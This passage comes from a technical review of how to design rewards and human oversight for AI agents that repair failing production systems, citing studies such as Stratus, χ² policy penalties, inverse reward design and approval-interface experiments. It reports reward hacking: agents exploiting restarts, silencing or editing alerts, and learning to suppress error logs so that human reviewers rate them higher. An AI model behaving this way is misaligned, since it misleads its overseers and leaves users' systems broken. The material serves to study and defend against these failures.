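Operators can answer this objection by listing the permitted actions instead of every possible harm, and that list can be short. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes seven actions. Each action's definition must state whether it is restartable, reversible or compensatable (a later action can make up for its effects), and a small trusted program checks that the agent may use the action on the chosen service. Destructive database changes aren't on the list, so the agent can't make them, whether or not the reward includes a penalty for lost data.

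Stratus, the repair agent that Clark and colleagues later tested, applies a similar rule to a wider range of commands. According to *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the agent runs a command that changes the system only if there is a matching undo command. Where possible, it replaces a destructive command with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

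Stratus groups up to 20 commands into a transaction, a set of changes that it either keeps or reverses as a whole. Before each transaction it records the state of the system and measures its severity:

$$\mu=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ the number of violated service-level agreements, and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. Severity is infinite if the whole system is down. If severity is higher after the transaction than before, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. If undo works perfectly and only one agent changes the system at a time, no completed transaction leaves severity above its starting level.

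Chen and colleagues tested the mechanism with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 repair problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| No retry | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

Retrying helped little unless Stratus first reversed its failed attempt. The test was small, with thirteen problems and one older model, but the gap between nine and three problems solved is large. The version that solved only two problems would have ranked best on average time alone. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, rates the evidence for Stratus two grades below that for agents with reported production use.

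The guarantee covers the system only before and after each transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a bad update raises severity from 15 to 30, and customers experience the higher severity until Stratus restores it to 15. Undo also can't recall an email or recover a sale that a shop lost during a failed repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for external interactions and for state inside applications.

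The severity score is another weighted sum of proxies. With equal weights, a repair that clears three alerts and violates two service agreements lowers severity by 1, so Stratus keeps it. Stratus would also keep a restart that clears an alert without fixing the fault. In eight problems from the ITBench benchmark, it exploited the fact that restarting the failing parts removed the injected faults. The researchers warn that this may not work in practice.

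Testing a repair on a copy of the system first could spare customers the failed attempts. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, which treats each AI-proposed repair as untrusted code. It tries the repair in a simulated copy, predicts how far the effects would spread, and allows the repair only if a rollback looks likely to succeed. The simulated run can reveal damage that nobody predicted, as long as the copy is realistic and something in it measures that damage.

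Limiting the agent to a short list of reversible actions therefore addresses much of the objection about catastrophic harm. It does less to prevent repeated small harms, because any sensible list would include restarts, and the agent can still use them too often.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The remedy of Laidlaw and colleagues can discourage such overuse without anyone naming it as a harm. They penalise an agent for departing from the base policy in their definition, such as the engineers' usual practice, and train it to maximise

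$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The $\chi^2$ term grows quickly when the agent does something that the base policy rarely does. Suppose there is only one kind of incident, and the agent always restarts the service. The term is 9 if engineers restart it one time in ten, 99 if they restart it one time in a hundred, and infinite if they never restart it.

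They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $g$ be the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde g$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under that policy. If the correlation between the two rewards is $r$, then

$$g\ \ge\ \frac{\tilde g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the term above. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has improved on the base policy's true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty, with $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy reward's standard deviation under the base policy.

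A common alternative compares only the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues use a blood-sugar simulation to show why this can fail. Their proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the base policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that each policy reaches reveals the difference. A recovery agent might similarly trigger restarts slightly more often and slowly fill a disk with crash files.

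The table gives the true reward in four of their five environments, where higher is better. Both penalties use the $\chi^2$ measure.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
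| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented reward hacking and improved on the base policy in all four environments. In the fifth, where a language model is trained on human preferences, the two penalties are equivalent, and true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.94 instead of falling to 9.16.

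These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. An operator can't do that, and can't calculate the recommended strength either, because the calculation requires the unknown correlation with the true reward. However, the penalties on states and actions worked reasonably well over a fairly wide range of strengths, so a rough estimate may be enough.

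Staying close to the base policy can also rule out large improvements. In the epidemic simulation, the agent closed only about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found in its tests that such objectives often couldn't both prevent hacking and reach the best policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead trains the agent against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, so that the agent depends less on the errors of any single proxy.

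How well this remedy works for a recovery agent depends on the engineers the agent imitates. If they always fix the memory leak properly, the penalty stops the agent from switching to restarts, even if nobody thought to count recurring failures against it. But the penalty discourages the agent from trying the lasting fix if the engineers restart the service every time.

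## Human review of objectives and actions

Engineers can also check an agent's objective and repairs, which uses their judgement more directly than penalising the agent for departing from their usual practice. "Human review" can mean four different tasks, each of which catches different failures.

| Review | When | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the reward | Before training | Missing costs, weights that accept too much risk | Loopholes nobody thought of, tampering with health checks |
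| Approving actions | During an incident | Destructive commands, changes to alert rules | Repairs that won't last, harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Learning from corrections | Between incidents | Trade-offs that operators repeatedly overrule | Harm that operators don't notice or the agent can't represent |
| Auditing closed incidents | Days or weeks later | Recurring faults, tickets closed too early | Rare failures, and it comes too late to prevent the first damage |

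Developers surveyed for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) didn't want AI to repair production systems without human oversight. How much that oversight protects those systems depends on how well people review the agent's objectives and actions.

### Examining the reward before training

Judging a reward by reading it is hard even for specialists. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small game in which an agent has to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing.

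They did much better with a score for how closely each reward agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. The score compares runs two at a time. If the reward and the expert agree on $P$ pairs and disagree on $Q$, with no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. With this score, participants chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's true objective, so it contained no mistakes. An operator's own ranking could overlook the same harms as the reward.

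In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on rewards set with the score's help landed on target in 63 per cent of test runs, compared with 20 per cent without it. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants in both studies started with a suitable list of things to reward, so the experiments didn't test whether reviewers notice when a term is missing. Missing terms are the main fault of repair time as a reward.

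*AI Finds A Way* concludes that new objectives should not be trusted, even after extensive experiments.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that allows for its designer's omissions. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

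Suppose a designer trains a recovery agent in a simulator of web servers that store no data. The reward subtracts 1 point per minute of repair and has no term for data loss. A reward with a heavy penalty for data loss would have produced the same behaviour in that simulator, so the missing term is not evidence that the designer doesn't care about data loss.

To make this precise, let a reward be a set of weights $w$ on measurable features of an incident, such as minutes taken and orders lost. If the designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

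$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the vector of average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. $P(w)$ is the agent's initial belief, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. No action in the simulator loses orders, so the weight on lost orders cancels out and the agent remains as unsure about it as before.

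The agent then samples several plausible sets of weights and picks the action whose lowest score across them is highest. Suppose it has to repair a database. A restart takes 2 minutes and loses 100 orders, while switching to a spare takes 10 minutes and loses none. An agent that takes its reward literally would restart the database, because that scores −2 points instead of −10. The cautious agent considers that each lost order might subtract a point, which would give the restart a score of −102, so it switches to the spare.

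Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose designer had never considered lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when each type of ground had its own feature. The method also worked with raw sensor readings, but less well when a classifier had sorted every square into a familiar type. A recovery agent that sees only "healthy" or "unhealthy" would have the same difficulty, because those labels don't show data loss.

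The agent may also avoid unfamiliar options that would help, so it might not use a new backup system that restores data in seconds. A more serious limit is that inverse reward design assumes the designer's reward was roughly right for the training environment. If the simulator had included databases and the designer had forgotten to penalise lost orders, the agent would have taken the losses as evidence that losing orders was acceptable. For the same reason, the method wouldn't correct a repair-time reward that ignores recurring faults if those faults were already common in training.

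*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment and combining them as evidence of the intended reward. An operations team could write one reward for web servers and another for databases.

### Approving individual actions

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step, which may look harmless. For example, an agent might stop copying data to a spare database to reduce load, then ask half an hour later to move customers to that spare. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they lose the orders placed in that half hour.

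*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people miss such problems. Eighty volunteers reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each used one of four interfaces to judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
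|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped reviewers. The extra benefit of the summary is less certain, because the 95 per cent interval for its effect runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the summary.

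The volunteers made only 12 decisions, so they also had little time to get bored. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. According to the website Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier caught 89 per cent. The share people caught fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the result. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands.

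A similar change appears over months of code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

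None of these studies had engineers judge proposed repairs during an outage, so their figures are only a rough guide to how many bad repairs an on-call engineer would catch. An engineer knows the system better than a volunteer but may be half asleep and under pressure to restore service.

### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

Review can reduce total downtime even though it lengthens each repair. Suppose one proposed repair in twenty is bad, and stopping it saves 480 minutes of downtime. Wrongly rejecting a good repair costs 40 minutes, and waiting for a reviewer adds 10 minutes to every incident. If engineers performed like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, the results per incident would be:

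- with the short description, 10.8 minutes saved and 13.2 lost
- with the summary, 18.2 minutes saved and 15.4 lost

Whether the same review policy does good or harm therefore depends on the interface. If engineers can identify in advance a risky quarter of proposals that contains all the bad repairs, they need to review only that quarter. This keeps the full saving and cuts the average wait to 2.5 minutes.

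Reviewers will probably consider each request more carefully when they receive fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred, but its results come from modelling, not tests on people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking.

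Mean time to repair can make useful human review look bad. It includes the 10-minute wait for review in every incident, but if a bad repair would have caused a separate outage later, it doesn't reflect the benefit of preventing that outage. Total downtime accounts for both the wait and the prevented outage.

### Rewarding an agent for asking

An agent can also decide for itself when to involve a human, but its reward may discourage this. Suppose a successful repair earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and escalation earns $e$. An agent that expects to succeed with probability $p$ attempts the repair when

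$$2p-1>e,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1+e}{2}$$

If there is no penalty for escalating ($e=0$), the agent attempts any repair with a better than even chance of success. With a penalty of 0.8 points, it attempts any repair with a chance above 10 per cent. A bonus of 0.8 for every incident handled without escalation has the same effect, though it may look like a harmless reward for independence.

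Benzon (2026), in *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures*, warns against such a bonus. Benzon's agent can respond to a failed data-processing job by retrying it, converting data to the expected format, rolling back, quarantining the data, logging the problem or escalating. Making escalation an ordinary action lets the agent learn when escalating is best.

In Benzon's simulation, the agent resolved 74.6 per cent of incidents and avoided escalation in 88.6 per cent. At least 14 per cent of incidents were therefore neither resolved nor escalated to a human, and a bonus for non-escalation would have rewarded the agent for all of them. The reported average repair time of 5.24 minutes covers only resolved incidents, so it excludes these failures.

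A safety rule outside the learned policy reduces the problem. If the agent proposes a passive response to a critical fault, such as logging it, the rule escalates the fault instead. In a separate comparison, the rule lowered the rate of non-escalation by about 15 percentage points. Training can't weaken the rule, because the policy has no control over it.

All the incidents were synthetic, and a hand-written policy succeeded as often as the learned one. As a next step, Benzon suggests running the agent in "shadow mode", in which it recommends repairs for real incidents but can't carry them out. Engineers can then compare its choices with their own.

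Escalation is especially valuable where humans are much better at the repair. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of cases and the best automated method repaired 17.9 per cent. But if the reward favoured escalation too much, the agent would flood engineers with requests. Dai and colleagues try to balance these concerns by adjusting escalation to the engineers' workload, the importance of the service and the agent's confidence in its diagnosis.

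### Learning from operators' corrections

Operators can also teach an agent by showing it what they would do. *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (Sanabria, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2024) describes a framework in which a developer writes a monitor, a yes-or-no condition that identifies a failure. When a failure occurs, the framework records the user's corrective actions and rewards those that return the system to a valid state. It combines the best actions into a repair that it can use next time without help.

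The framework was tested on a simulated network of 25 wireless sensors, where users chose corrections to save energy or reduce lost messages. The repairs it learned, which nobody had written in advance, were correct for 411 of 603 events, compared with 420 for the simulator's built-in rules.

The monitor's checks still determine what counts as repaired, so gaps in those checks affect what the agent learns. Suppose operators always save a queue of unsent orders before restarting a service. If the monitor checks only whether the service responds, saving the queue earns no reward, and the agent may learn to restart the service without saving the queue first.

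An agent may also misunderstand why somebody corrected it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied robots that learn from a person's physical pushes. When the person pushed for a reason the robot couldn't represent, the robot changed its objective in ways the person hadn't intended. Similarly, if an engineer cancels a restart to protect customers' orders, an agent that can represent only time and computing cost might conclude that the engineer likes slow repairs. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot learn less from corrections that none of its possible objectives explains well.

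People also struggle to tell whether their corrections helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* by Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), 280 participants corrected an agent in a simple game, and 211 of them then chose between its old and new versions. When the new version was worse overall, participants chose the old one 42 per cent of the time if they had watched both in the situation they had just corrected, and 73 per cent of the time if they had watched both in the situation where the two versions' scores differed most.

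Finding that situation required the game's true score, which operators don't have for a live service. They can instead replay past incidents in which the old and new agents choose different repairs, and compare the likely consequences.

### When approval becomes the target

If training rewards an agent for human approval, approval becomes another proxy. A reviewer who sees only a cleared alert and a closed ticket will approve the same false repairs that score well on an automatic metric based on those signals.

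*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a mathematical example in which an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can use a command that records errors or one that suppresses them. If the installation fails silently, the person is likely to believe that the agent never attempted it, which they rate higher than a failed attempt. Training on the person's judgement can therefore teach the agent to hide errors. Making the person more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may then mark down honest work that leaves the same log.

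Hossain and colleagues' interface offers a partial defence because its summary comes from a separate recorder rather than the agent's own account. But in a test without human reviewers, the monitoring system detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, so reviewers would have had no warning of the rest.

### Auditing closed incidents

An auditor who reviews an incident weeks later can see whether the fault came back, which nobody could know when approving the repair. The audit has to group incidents by service and cause, because a two-minute restart of a leaking service looks fine unless the auditor can see that it was one of 120 that month.

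Random samples can easily miss uncommon problems. If 2 per cent of closed incidents hide a bad repair, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad repairs, the chance of finding one in the larger sample falls to 78 per cent.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) shows how agents can assist with such audits. The study followed 232 support tickets at Amazon Web Services over 17 weeks. An agent advised the engineer on each new ticket. In the second half, after each ticket closed, another agent compared that advice with the actual resolution and suggested changes to the repair instructions for engineers to review.

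This comparison can reveal gaps in the instructions, but it would miss a bad repair that an engineer had accepted, because it treats the recorded resolution as correct. The study also doesn't show whether the audits improved repairs. The weekly average resolution time for automatic alarms ranged from less than one day to almost nine days in the second half, and D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that many outside factors affect it.

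### A worked review of one reward

Suppose a team proposes a reward for an agent that looks after a shop's checkout service. The agent earns 50 points when the alert clears, loses 1 point for each minute until then, and loses 40 points for calling an engineer. The episode ends when the alert clears, the agent calls an engineer, or 45 minutes pass.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends choosing the objectives first, then the measurable outcomes, and finally the weights. The reviewers therefore begin by asking the engineers to rank four responses to a memory leak from best to worst.

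| Response | Proposed reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes the leak in 40 minutes | 10 | −40 |
| The agent calls an engineer, who fixes it in 60 minutes | −40 | −70 |
| The agent restarts the service for 2 minutes, 120 times a month | 48 each time | −240 |
| The agent silences the alert after 1 minute, and the outage lasts 8 hours | 49 | −480 |

The proposed reward agrees with the engineers on only one of the six pairs, which gives an agreement score of −0.67. The reviewers then work through the following questions.

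| Question | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward rank outcomes as the engineers do? | No, it favours silencing the alert and repeated restarts | Charge 1 point per minute of downtime over 30 days, whoever ends it |
| Can the agent alter the measurement? | Yes, it can edit the alert rule | Measure failed customer requests from a separate system that the agent can't edit |
| How likely must a repair be to succeed before the agent tries it? | About 6 per cent | Cut the charge for calling an engineer to 10 points, and count all downtime after a failed repair |
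| What can the agent damage at no cost? | Orders held in memory | Require approval for any restart that would discard them |
| Which situations did training leave out? | Database failures | Let the agent only recommend database repairs until engineers have checked its choices |
| Who would notice a bad repair? | Nobody, once the ticket closes | Audit incidents after 30 days, grouped by cause |

The 6 per cent figure assumes that a successful repair takes 5 minutes and earns 45 points, while a failed one loses 45. Under the revised reward, an agent that spends 45 minutes on a failed repair must then call an engineer, who needs another hour. It therefore tries a repair only if the chance of success is above 41 per cent. If a failed attempt would leave the engineer with eight hours of work, the threshold rises to 88 per cent. Under the proposed reward, the threshold was the same however much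 damage a failure did.

The revised reward agrees with the engineers on all six pairs, but the reviewers chose those pairs with known faults in mind. After training, they should add examples from the agent's own behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that includes undesirable behaviour and changing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original run still scores higher than the changed one, the reward probably has another loophole.
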